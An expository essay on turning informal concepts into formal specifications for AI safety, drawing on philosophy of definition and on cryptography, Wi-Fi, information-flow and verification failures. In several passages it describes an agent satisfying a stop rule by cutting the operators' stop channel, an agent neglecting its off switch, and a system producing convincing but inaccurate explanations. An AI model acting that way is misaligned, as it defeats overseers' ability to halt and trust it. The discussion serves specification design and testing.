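Dutilh Novaes and Reck point out that similarity and fruitfulness conflict. A formal definition that matched the informal notion perfectly would tell us nothing new, but one that departs from it may no longer be about the same thing. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that Carnap's method of explication changes the subject in this way. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language, so it is no loss if they disappear. This reply is less convincing for safety requirements, because a patient whose injury falls outside the formal definition of harm loses the protection that the rule was meant to give.

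Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, apply this kind of conceptual engineering to the term "AI safety". They compare three conceptions of the field. The first includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, the second focuses on catastrophes that future systems might cause, and the third treats the field as a branch of safety engineering. They judge each conception by how well it explains what the field's typical research programmes have in common and how well it helps to reduce harm. They favour the first because it includes work on bias and privacy as well as on catastrophes, and lets people judge each project on its merits.

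Their conclusion depends on those purposes. Someone who wanted the term to direct scarce funding towards preventing human extinction might choose the second conception. They also distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides their decisions, and argue that many AI safety researchers profess the broad conception but work with a narrower one. Specification writers can make the same mistake if they ask experts to define harm but never check the definition against the cases those experts would call harmful.

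### Cases that nobody foresaw

Friedrich Waismann, another philosopher of the Vienna Circle, argued in 1945 that most empirical terms have *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a term has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Our use of "cat" and "gold" doesn't determine whether those words apply in these cases.

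Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can remove the vagueness by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. They cannot remove open texture this way, because they don't know in advance where doubt will arise.

Some philosophers reply that a term like "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we have, so science will eventually settle the doubtful cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they note that people also classify things for purposes other than science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. This objection matters for a theory of language, but anyone writing a specification has the same practical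 problem either way, because people will have to apply the definition to cases that nobody considered.

The reply about gold is also little help with terms like "consent" or "halted", which do not name natural substances. They are more like "mother", an example Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn. The word was clear enough while the same woman produced the egg and carried the child. Once medicine could separate the two roles, it made little sense to ask which woman was the real mother.

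"Halted" similarly presupposes that an agent's work stops when the agent does, which is false if the agent has delegated its work. Shapiro and Roberts say the community can decide whether the word applies to the new case, let the word have several meanings, or coin new terms. Letting a word have several meanings is a bad choice for a specification, because two rules might then use the same predicate differently. Separate predicates for "this program has stopped" and "everything it started has stopped" would be safer.

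According to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann contrasted these empirical concepts with mathematical ones, which have a closed texture. The stop rule G (request → F≤5 halted) contains both kinds. Its operators have exact mathematical definitions that no discovery about the world will change, but *request* and *halted* are as open-textured as the words they came from.

### Definitions that change under counterexamples

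Even mathematicians have had to revise their definitions when unexpected cases turned up. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) retells one such history as a conversation in an imaginary classroom. The class discusses the formula V − E + F = 2 for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

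The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The teacher imagines that the surface is made of rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. Since one face is gone, we now have to show that V − E + F = 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Finally, the teacher removes the triangles one by one, in an order that keeps the total the same, until only one is left, for which V − E + F = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

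The pupils soon find counterexamples, and one of them, Delta, defends the formula by changing the definitions:

| Counterexample | V − E + F | Delta's response |
|---|---|---|
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces must meet at every edge |
| A spiky solid whose faces are 12 five-pointed stars | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | The edges of a polygon may not cross |
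| A picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through every point in space, some plane must cut the solid in a single polygon |
| A cylinder | 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 | An edge must have two ends |

Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. It can save any claim, but each new definition exists only to exclude the latest awkward case. Another pupil mockingly proposes to define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula true by definition and leave nothing to investigate.

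A better response is to ask which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. The picture frame has a hole through it, so it can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. The proof therefore applies only to solids that can be. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that the formula turned out to identify a worthwhile class, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. But the paper disagrees with Lakatos about whether his method of proofs and refutations produces such changes.

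Carey and Everitt's caution condition is a repair of this better kind because it supplies the premise their proof would otherwise lack. By contrast, declaring that a hospital dependent on its AI system "isn't really a user" would be monster-barring. Defining harm as whatever the specification forbids would repeat the pupil's joke, since the specification would then rule out harm by definition.

### Definitions that something optimises against

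Carnap allowed a definition to differ from the informal concept it replaces in a minority of cases. This is often harmless in science, because the things being defined don't respond to the definition. Defining "fish" to exclude whales, for example, doesn't change how whales behave. But an AI system that searches for the best way to satisfy a specification may concentrate on the cases where the specification is wrong.

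This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the law as the principle that a proxy stops being a good proxy once something optimises for it. His example is a story about a Soviet nail factory, which made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and nails more like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight instead.

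Optimisation can make an agent much more likely to act on a formal definition's errors. Suppose a definition of harm wrongly passes one plan in 10,000. An agent that picks plans at random will choose such a plan about once in 10,000 tries. An agent that compares 100,000 plans will have about ten such plans to choose from, and if doing harm makes a plan faster or cheaper, it may well choose one of them. The definition wrongly passes the same share of plans in both cases, but only the first agent chooses them at that rate.

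Wentworth wants a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended even under heavy optimisation, which he calls a *True Name*. He disputes the common view that this is impossible because every definition is an imperfect proxy, using an example from computer security. Engineers try to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio by ensuring that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. An adversary can still extract information using fourth-order statistics, which involve products of four signal values.

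For example, suppose the internal signal X is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y has the same size as X but a random sign. The correlation is zero because, for any value of X, the positive and negative values of Y cancel out. But an adversary who receives a Y of 3 knows that X is either 3 or −3. A fourth-order statistic can detect this dependence, since the average of X²Y² is 41 but would be 25 if the signals were independent.

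The right requirement is zero *mutual information*, which is defined as

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values that can occur together. In this example it equals 1 bit, half of the 2 bits needed to identify X. It is zero only if P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y) for every pair, which means Y has the same probabilities whatever X is. No amount of computation on Y can then improve a guess about X.

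This example proves that some definitions withstand optimisation, but applying the definition to each leak separately can miss what the leaks reveal together. Suppose X is a single bit, one leak carries a random bit, and a second leak carries a 1 if X equals that random bit and a 0 otherwise. Each leak on its own has zero mutual information with X, yet an adversary who receives both can work out X exactly. The engineers therefore have to apply the definition to everything the adversary can observe, taken together, and they have to identify those observations themselves because even a perfect definition doesn't specify them.

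As a decisive test of a True Name, Wentworth proposes showing, by both proof and experiment, that systems which meet the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. This resembles Carnap's fruitfulness, except that the results serve as evidence that the definition is right. Carey and Everitt's theorem that acceptable shutdown behaviour leaves people no worse off than the neutral level is a result of this type, although so far it covers only the mathematical half of the test.

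Some problems can be solved without a True Name. Wentworth acknowledges that competition and reputation solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and that people could see that one-time pad encryption was secure before they could prove it. But he adds that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong by accident, and that with a powerful AI system they might not notice a mistake until it was too late. A definition therefore needs to be stricter when the system optimises harder and when people would have no chance to correct a mistake.

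### When to start formalising

People trained in mathematics are often relieved to have a formula because they can finally prove things. But they may become attached to it and study its properties without checking whether it still fits the notion they began with. A mathematician's taste for elegance and generality can make this worse. A specification is bad if it leaves out an important case for the sake of elegance.

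An author can guard against this by putting off the mathematics for a while and collecting examples of what the concept covers and excludes. Once there is a formula, the author can assume it is wrong and look for where it fails. It also helps to develop rival formulas that disagree. Comparing the two causal definitions of harm exposed weaknesses in both.

Wentworth recommends formalising a concept for one application at a time, working out what each application requires, and then looking for a definition that serves them all. He doesn't expect a good definition from fewer than three uses, and compares the process to locating a point on a map by triangulation. For a chatbot, for example, "halted" could mean that the program has ended. But a robot arm holding a heavy load over someone has to keep gripping after its program stops, and a system running an electricity network has to hand over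 control before it can stop safely. A definition written only for the chatbot would omit both requirements.

The case for formalising early is that it exposes confusion which ordinary language hides. Carnap's work on the concept of confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, shows how. Consider this argument:

1. The evidence "the agent halted on Monday" supports the hypothesis "the agent halted on Monday and will never harm anyone", since half of the hypothesis has turned out to be true.
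2. That hypothesis implies "the agent will never harm anyone".
3. So the fact that the agent halted on Monday supports the claim that it will never harm anyone.

By the same reasoning, any statement would support any other. The mistake is that the argument uses "supports" in two senses. It may mean that evidence E *raises* the probability of hypothesis H, so that P(H | E) > P(H), or that E makes H *highly probable*, so that P(H | E) exceeds some threshold. Step 1 is true in the first sense. The step from 2 to 3 assumes that evidence supporting a hypothesis also supports whatever the hypothesis implies, which is valid only in the second sense. Carnap admitted in the preface to the second edition of his book that he had confused the two senses in places in the first edition.

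Dutilh Novaes and Reck add that formal rules can correct biased judgement, because applying a rule mechanically interrupts habits of thought. They cite simple statistical formulas that predict outcomes from a few measurements. These formulas do better than expert judgement in about 60% of cases and equally well in the rest. One rule for telling neurotic from psychotic patients is right 70% of the time, compared with 55% to 67% for experts. But researchers could test those formulas against what later happened. A definition of harm can only be tested against people's judgements, which the definition is partly meant to correct.

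People who oppose formalizing a property early mainly object to trusting the formula too soon, while supporters point to what people learn by writing one. Soares and colleagues could show that an indifferent agent neglects its own off switch only because somebody had written down the correction term, and nobody had to deploy such an agent to find this out.

### Can any fixed specification secure alignment?

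A more radical objection is that no formal definition of human values can be adequate, however carefully developed. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) raises this objection against every method that optimises an AI system towards a formal representation of values, whether a reward function, a list of written principles or a model of people's preferences. Spizzirri argues from three premises that such methods cannot, by themselves, make a system keep the same values as it gains abilities, meets new situations and acts more independently.

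David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what ought to be done. A person's preference for one answer over another may reflect a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice looks the same in each case. More data of this kind would not show which choices a system ought to respect.

This is a serious problem for methods that infer values from behaviour, but the operators who wrote the stop rule did not infer it from data. The rule expresses their decision that the agent ought to halt when they tell it to. Spizzirri objects to the similar approach of assuming that people have a utility function and then estimating it, arguing that the assumption is itself a claim about values. The stop rule does not rely on that assumption. It needs only the endorsement of people with the authority to give it, and we can ask them whether they endorse it.

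The second premise comes from Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no utility function can represent human values completely. Spizzirri considers systems that leave some outcomes unranked, but argues that they only postpone the problem, because they must eventually act and favour one value over another.

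A specification that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour does not need a complete ranking. People who disagree about liberty and equality can still agree that an agent must not disable its off switch. The agent may have to choose between several acceptable actions, but this no more shows that it has bad values than having to choose between two good careers shows that a person does. A ranking does matter when rules conflict, for instance if an agent can obey a request to halt only by abandoning a patient in the middle of an operation. Somebody then has to decide which rule comes first, and people may reasonably disagree.

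Spizzirri's third premise, which he calls the extended frame problem, is that any fixed encoding of values will stop fitting the world because the AI system itself changes the world. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system then learns to produce clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or accurate, a distinction the developers never had to make before, and human raters cannot reliably tell whether a clear explanation is also accurate. "Consent" may become ambiguous in the same way if people approve an assistant's actions only because it has cultivated their trust.

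This is Waismann's open texture in a more troublesome form, since the system that has to obey the definition also produces the unforeseen cases. It is the strongest of the three premises, and it applies to "halted" as well as to "transparent". Developers could revise the specification when its concepts change, but Spizzirri argues that each revision produces another fixed encoding with the same defects, so they would never catch up with the changes the system causes. That would rule out a specification that had to stay correct forever. If it only has to hold until the next revision, people need to notice the change and respond before the system does serious damage, and the premise alone doesn't show whether they can.

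Spizzirri also argues that the three problems reinforce each other. Developers can learn values from data only if people's choices converge, but plural values prevent this. Weighing those values against each other requires a moral basis that data cannot provide. And any solution developers encode will go out of date. But the problems reinforce each other in this way only when someone tries to represent human values as a whole, and a limited safety specification doesn't have to encode everything people care about. Spizzirri describes the argument as limiting what such methods can achieve, not as showing that they are useless, and accepts that partial specifications of processes and constraints, revised over time, may work in practice.

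Spizzirri would rather let values emerge as a system develops through interaction, much as children acquire theirs. Developers would still have to specify the training environment and the criteria for success, and Spizzirri concedes that values that emerged this way would be at least as hard to verify as specified ones.

Limiting a specification to a few requirements leaves fewer terms to define, but each definition still has to withstand the same optimisation pressure from a capable system.

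## What happened when systems were proved to meet definitions that later failed?

Cryptographers have worked for decades against attackers who look for whatever a definition leaves out. Several of their definitions turned out to be too weak after people had proved that systems met them. The same happened in computer security, machine learning and the engineering of large databases.

### Encryption that was safe only from eavesdroppers

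*Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) shows that the original form of RSA, a widely used cipher, falls far short of the sealed envelope that engineers often imagine an encrypted message to be. Bob publishes two numbers, e and n, so anyone can encrypt a message m for him by computing c = mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. Only Bob has the private key that reverses the calculation. But the same message always produces the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper who knows that Alice will tell her broker to buy, sell or hold IBM shares can encrypt all three orders himself and see which one matches hers.

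In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali proposed a definition that rules this out, called *semantic security*. Under this definition, a ciphertext gives an eavesdropper with realistic computing power no useful information about the message. An equivalent version uses a game in which the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

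Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme that encrypts one bit at a time. This scheme sends a random square modulo n for a 0 and a random non-square for a 1, so each bit has many possible encryptions. The non-squares are of a kind that nobody knows how to tell from squares without the factors of n. Goldwasser and Micali proved that the scheme meets the definition if telling the two apart is as hard as mathematicians believe.

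The attacker in this definition only listens. An attacker who can also alter messages can flip the hidden bit without knowing it, because multiplying a ciphertext by a non-square of the right kind turns squares into non-squares and vice versa. If he can then get Bob to decrypt the altered ciphertext, he also learns the original bit. Plain RSA has the same weakness. A competitor who intercepts Alice's encrypted bid can multiply it by (9/10)ᵉ and submit a bid exactly 10% lower without learning the amount.

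Cryptographers had noticed the gap early. Shoup, in *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security*, dates two stronger definitions to 1990 and 1991. In the stronger one, the attacker plays the same guessing game but may also have any ciphertext except the challenge decrypted, both before and after receiving the challenge. Many people regarded such attacks as a theoretical worry, since no sensible server would decrypt ciphertexts on request.

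In 1998, Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed that a server could give away enough by sending error messages. SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, padded each message before encrypting it with RSA, so that the padded block always began with the bytes 0 and 2. A server that decrypted a block without this beginning reported an error. The attack on an intercepted ciphertext c, which hides a padded message m, works as follows:

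1. The attacker picks a number s and sends the server c·sᵉ mod n, which decrypts to m·s mod n.
2. If the server accepts the format, the attacker knows that m·s mod n lies between 2B and 3B, where B is a known power of two. This confines m to certain intervals.
3. The attacker repeats this with other values of s, and each acceptance removes some of the remaining candidates, until only one is left.

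Bleichenbacher estimated that only about one random block in 360,000 has the right format for a 1,024-bit key, so the attacker spends most attempts getting the first few blocks accepted. After that, the attacker can choose s so that about one attempt in eleven succeeds, and each success roughly halves the range. The attack needs about a million ciphertexts in total, which is feasible against a busy server.

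The attack did not refute a theorem, because nobody had proved the padding secure. People had only hoped that it would fix RSA. But the attack showed that the missing attacker power had to be taken seriously, since a single yes-or-no answer per ciphertext was enough.

In the same year, *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (Cramer and Shoup, 1998) presented a scheme that meets the 1991 definition under standard assumptions. The RSA standard moved to a different padding method, OAEP, which at the time had only a heuristic argument for its security. That argument assumed hash functions with properties that, as Shoup pointed out, no real hash function can have. Even a sound scheme's software could leak information, for example if a server took longer to reject one kind of faulty message than another.

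### A Wi-Fi proof that stayed true

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router agree on a fresh key by exchanging four messages, known as the four-way handshake. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues analysed this handshake formally. According to the cryptography blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), they found that, under various assumptions, the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them.

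In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without learning the key or guessing the password. When a laptop joins a WPA2 network, it installs the key after receiving the third message of the handshake, and sets a packet counter to zero. It then encrypts each packet using the key and the current counter value. The laptop sends a fourth message to confirm the installation, and if the router doesn't receive it, the router sends the third message again. An attacker can therefore block the fourth message and let the repeated third message through. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to zero, so it encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used.

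Reusing a counter value with the same key breaks the encryption because the cipher encrypts each packet with a mask computed from the key and the counter. Two packets with the same counter value have the same mask, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one can read the other. According to *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, an attacker could decrypt packets and, by hijacking connections, insert malicious content into unencrypted web traffic.

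The 2005 result still held because the handshake did keep the key secret. Researchers had also proved the encryption method secure, provided that no counter value was used twice with the same key. Nobody had proved that the handshake prevented such reuse.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, each enough to hide the attack. The 2005 analysis did not consider the properties of the encryption that would use the key. It modelled only one of the protocol's several counters and assumed that this counter never went down, which is false for devices that follow the standard. It also treated the handshake as a straight sequence of steps, leaving out the transitions that allow a counter to reset.

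The repair took more than one attempt. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and argued informally that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways to bypass both. They concluded that "preventing key reinstallations is harder than expected" and called for formal models.

Cremers and colleagues built a model that includes repeated messages, key renewals and a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. They also made the pessimistic assumption that an attacker who sees the cipher reuse one counter value learns the whole key. The model reproduces the attacks when the protocol is unpatched. They proved that, with two patches Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, the keys stay secret and both sides agree on them. The 2017 patch forbids a device to reset the counter of a key it is already using, and the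 2018 patch makes it delete the key for broadcast messages before it enters the power-saving mode. The proof needed about 70 intermediate results, and the hardest part was showing that no counter value recurs, which earlier analyses had ignored.

### Secrecy as the absence of influence

A military computer may hold both secret and unclassified files. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed defining secrecy on such a system as *noninterference*. According to SRI, where they developed the theory, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees. *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, stresses that Goguen and Meseguer separated the policy, which defines the security requirements, from the model, which describes what the system does.

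For a deterministic system, this can be an equation. Let w be any sequence of commands, let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of users with secret clearance, and let out(w) be what the other users see. Then, for every w,

out(w) = out(purge(w))

Suppose a secret user creates a file and an ordinary user then lists the names of all files. If the new name appears in the list, the equation fails, even if the ordinary user can't open the file.

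To prove the equation, it is enough to show that a secret command never changes the part of the state that ordinary users can observe, and that what they observe after one of their own commands depends only on what they could observe before. The equation then follows by induction on the length of w, so a proof does not have to compare whole runs.

The definition does not work for systems that make random choices. If a program prints a random number, out(w) has no single value, and two runs of the same commands can produce different outputs even though no secret has influenced them. Researchers therefore replaced the equation with conditions about what is possible. Under nondeducibility, for instance, an ordinary user must never be able to rule out any sequence of secret commands from what they see.

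Nondeducibility is too weak a condition. A program that prints a secret bit correctly 99% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise satisfies it, because both values of the secret remain possible whatever the program prints. Yet an observer who trusts the output will be right 99% of the time. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean argues that nondeducibility is a theory of information sharing and proposes a theory of information flow instead. He found that handling the causes of an output properly in such a theory is "very tricky".

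Connecting two components can create another difficulty. Daryl McCullough devised an example in the 1980s that works roughly as follows. Two machines handle secret messages, and each can send extra secret messages at random. When a stop signal arrives, each publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. On its own, neither announcement reveals anything about the secret inputs, because a random extra message could always have changed the result.

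Suppose the two machines are connected so that each sends its messages only to the other, and machine A also receives secret messages from outside. Both machines count every message that passes between them, so these messages affect both counts equally, and the two announcements differ exactly when A has received an odd number of messages from outside. The connected system therefore leaks the secret, even though each machine keeps it when used alone. McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, which such connections preserve.

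Secrecy can also be lost when engineers start with a loose specification and then settle the choices it leaves open. Settling those choices preserves safety properties in the strict sense, because removing permitted runs cannot add a forbidden one. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that security properties tend not to be preserved. For example, a specification might allow a program to print either 0 or 1, whatever the secret bit is. A programmer could settle that choice by always printing the secret bit. The specification allows every run of the finished program, yet the program reveals the secret. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, so whether a run leaks depends on which other runs could have happened.

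The original definition was also too strict for some useful systems. A device that encrypts secret files and sends them over a public network violates it, because the secret files influence what people on the network see. John Rushby's 1992 report *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* extends the definition to policies that permit influence only along certain routes. For example, a policy can allow secret files to affect the network through the encryption device but not directly.

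### Robustness to changes that matter

A small change to an image, invisible to people, can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers responded with a formal requirement, *local robustness*. For an image x with correct label y, and a network f, it reads:

∀x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε → f(x′) = y

The network must give the same correct answer for an image x and every image x′ within distance ε of it. The distance is the largest change to any single pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1. The formula is easy to state, and for some networks a verifier can prove that it holds for a given image.

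The formula assumes that changes within the bound never alter what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They examined a network proved to classify 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel. That bound is large enough for a black pixel and a white one to become similar shades of grey.

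The researchers altered 100 images automatically by finding a similar-looking image of another digit, aligning it with the original, and changing the original to resemble it as closely as the bound allowed. One of them also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

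| | People saw a different digit | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images altered automatically | 37% | 63% |
| 50 images altered by hand | 88% | 12% |

The network still gave the automatically altered images their original labels 96% of the time, as the proof required, but those labels were now wrong.

Training for robustness made this problem worse. Some images altered within a bound of 0.3 had changed people's answers. An ordinary network agreed with people on a third of these images, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. Even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary one.

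A smaller ε would exclude many of these alterations, but it would also leave the network unprotected against larger changes that don't affect the correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same overall distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird plainly visible. The network should change its answer for the pineapple but not for the noise, and no single bound on distance can require both.

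A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, we could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Anyone who could write the correct specification would therefore already have a perfect classifier. Faster verifiers can extend robustness proofs to larger networks, but they don't make the distance match what people see any better.

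The experiment has limits. At the time, MNIST was the only image collection for which anyone could build networks that resisted such large changes, and the formula remains a reasonable requirement for small enough bounds. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on slightly rotated and shifted images also helped, though the robust networks still did worse than an ordinary one.

### Verified servers that crashed

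Large online services keep copies of their data on several servers so that the service continues when one of them fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs that their code was correct. For Verdi, the main property proved was linearizability, which means that clients see the same results as if one server had handled all requests one at a time.

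Through testing and code review, they found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a request always arrives in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | After a crash of the prover, a tool reported that any program was correct |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar program could never fail |
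| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, and some gave clients wrong results. Chapar's algorithm relied on a network that never loses or duplicates messages, but the developers used one that does both. If the network delivered an old update twice, it could overwrite a newer one, so that a client saw the reply to a message but not the message itself. Verdi deleted its old backup before it safely saved the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. In another case, the faulty function came from verified code. It ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a failure the proof did not rule out because it did not cover memory use.

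One of the specification bugs is disputed. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicate requests, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. A bank that relied on such a system could carry out the same transfer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that linearizability, as they understand it, does not include this guarantee, and that they had known it was missing. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

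Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none in the verified systems. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users. But they offer a plausible reason for finding none in the verified systems, which is that a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching flaw that hides it.

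They responded by building tests for the assumptions behind the proofs, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code, so verifying more of the system probably also helps. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes similar failures in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in finding such bugs, but it too regards a formal specification as a great starting point.

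### Kinds of error, and the definitions that survived

The definition of semantic security did not allow for attackers who can request decryptions. Omitting an attacker's power is the easiest kind of error to repair, because the new definition keeps the old security game and lets the attacker do more. Every scheme that is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks is also semantically secure, since the attacker can choose not to request any decryptions. The older definition is still the right one where attackers can only eavesdrop.

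Local robustness and nondeducibility both specified the wrong property. Assuming a stronger attacker would not have helped, because the definitions measured something other than what people cared about. Most of the failures in the distributed systems came from wrong assumptions about the environment, which developers could correct without changing the property. The Wi-Fi proof had two errors. Its model left out behaviour that the standard permits, and the property it proved, that the key stays secret, was not enough to keep messages secret. The bugs in verification tools were a different problem, because they made the check itself faulty.

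The definition of security against chosen ciphertexts did not need revising after Bleichenbacher's attack, although it was seven years older. It covered the attack because it specifies what the attacker can obtain rather than listing known methods. The attacker gets full decryptions of everything except the target, which is far more than the single bit that SSL servers revealed. Cremers and colleagues took the same approach when they assumed that one repeated counter value reveals the key.

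Noninterference remained useful in a narrower field. SRI reports that it has been quite successful as a foundation for military systems with several levels of secrecy, where the rule that secrets must not influence what ordinary users see is close to what the owners want. The consistency properties of the distributed protocols also held up, apart from the dispute over duplicate requests. These properties define correct behaviour by comparison with something simple, a single server that handles one request at a time.

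These cases can't show how often formal definitions fail, since most are well known because of their failures. The study of distributed systems comes closest to a fair sample because the systems were chosen before the results were known, but it covers only three prototypes.

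## How can a specification be tested before anyone relies on it?

Developers can test a program against its specification, but they have nothing similar to test the specification against. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intent behind it exists only in the user's head. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it could return [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without the number that occurred twice. A developer could write a precise specification for either reading, and studying the formulas would not show which one the user meant.

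Automated tests can find some faults in a specification without any information about what people meant it to require. For other faults, the tests can pick out the cases that people need to decide.

### Can any system satisfy it?

Suppose the designers of a surgical robot combine the stop rule with a second rule:

G (request → F≤5 halted)

G (operating → ¬halted)

The second rule says that the robot never halts while an operation is under way. A specification is *consistent* if at least one trace satisfies all of it, and a solver can check this by searching for such a trace. These two rules are consistent because a trace in which nobody sends a request and the robot never halts satisfies both.

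*Realisability* is a stricter test. A specification is realisable if some system can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Here the surgeons decide when to send a request and how long to operate. If they send a request and keep operating for the next five steps, the robot must halt in one of those six states and must not halt in any of them, so no robot can satisfy the specification.

Software checks realisability by treating the specification as a game. At each step the environment chooses the values of its predicates, and the system then chooses the values of its own. For safety properties in the strict sense, the algorithm starts with the positions in which a rule is broken. It then adds every position from which the environment can force the game into that set, and repeats this until it finds no more. If the set contains the starting position, the specification is unrealisable. Designers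 can use the environment's winning moves to see how their rules conflict and decide which rule takes precedence before the system is used on a patient.

Language models can do a rougher check on a specification that is still partly in prose. Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026), in *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, had a model review the rules for a simulation of how knowledge grows in an organisation. One rule set the probability of a new idea by dividing the number of ideas a group holds by the total number of ideas. The model flagged this as undefined at the start, when there are no ideas, although earlier in the same reply it had called the formula well-defined. It also flagged a real ambiguity about whether new links between people last beyond one round, but it recommended letting them accumulate, whereas the researchers wanted them to disappear after each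 round. Reviewing the rules first took about a sixth as long as correcting the simulation from its output, but this was a single case and the researchers had already built the simulation once.

### Does every part of the rule matter?

The stop rule on its own is realisable, but an agent can pass verification by cutting the operators' channel so that no stop command arrives. Vacuity detection is the standard way to catch this. It replaces part of the formula with something that makes the formula harder to satisfy, then runs the verifier again. If the system still passes, the original part made no difference to the result.

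| Replacement | New formula | What it means if the agent still passes |
|---|---|---|
| "false" for "F≤5 halted" | G ¬request | No request ever arrives |
| "true" for "request" | G F≤5 halted | The agent keeps halting whether or not anyone asks |

The first replacement detects an agent that always cuts the channel before anyone can use it. It also raises an alarm if the modellers forgot to include operators who send requests, so someone has to check which problem caused the alarm. The second detects an agent that is permanently switched off, which satisfies the stop rule but is useless.

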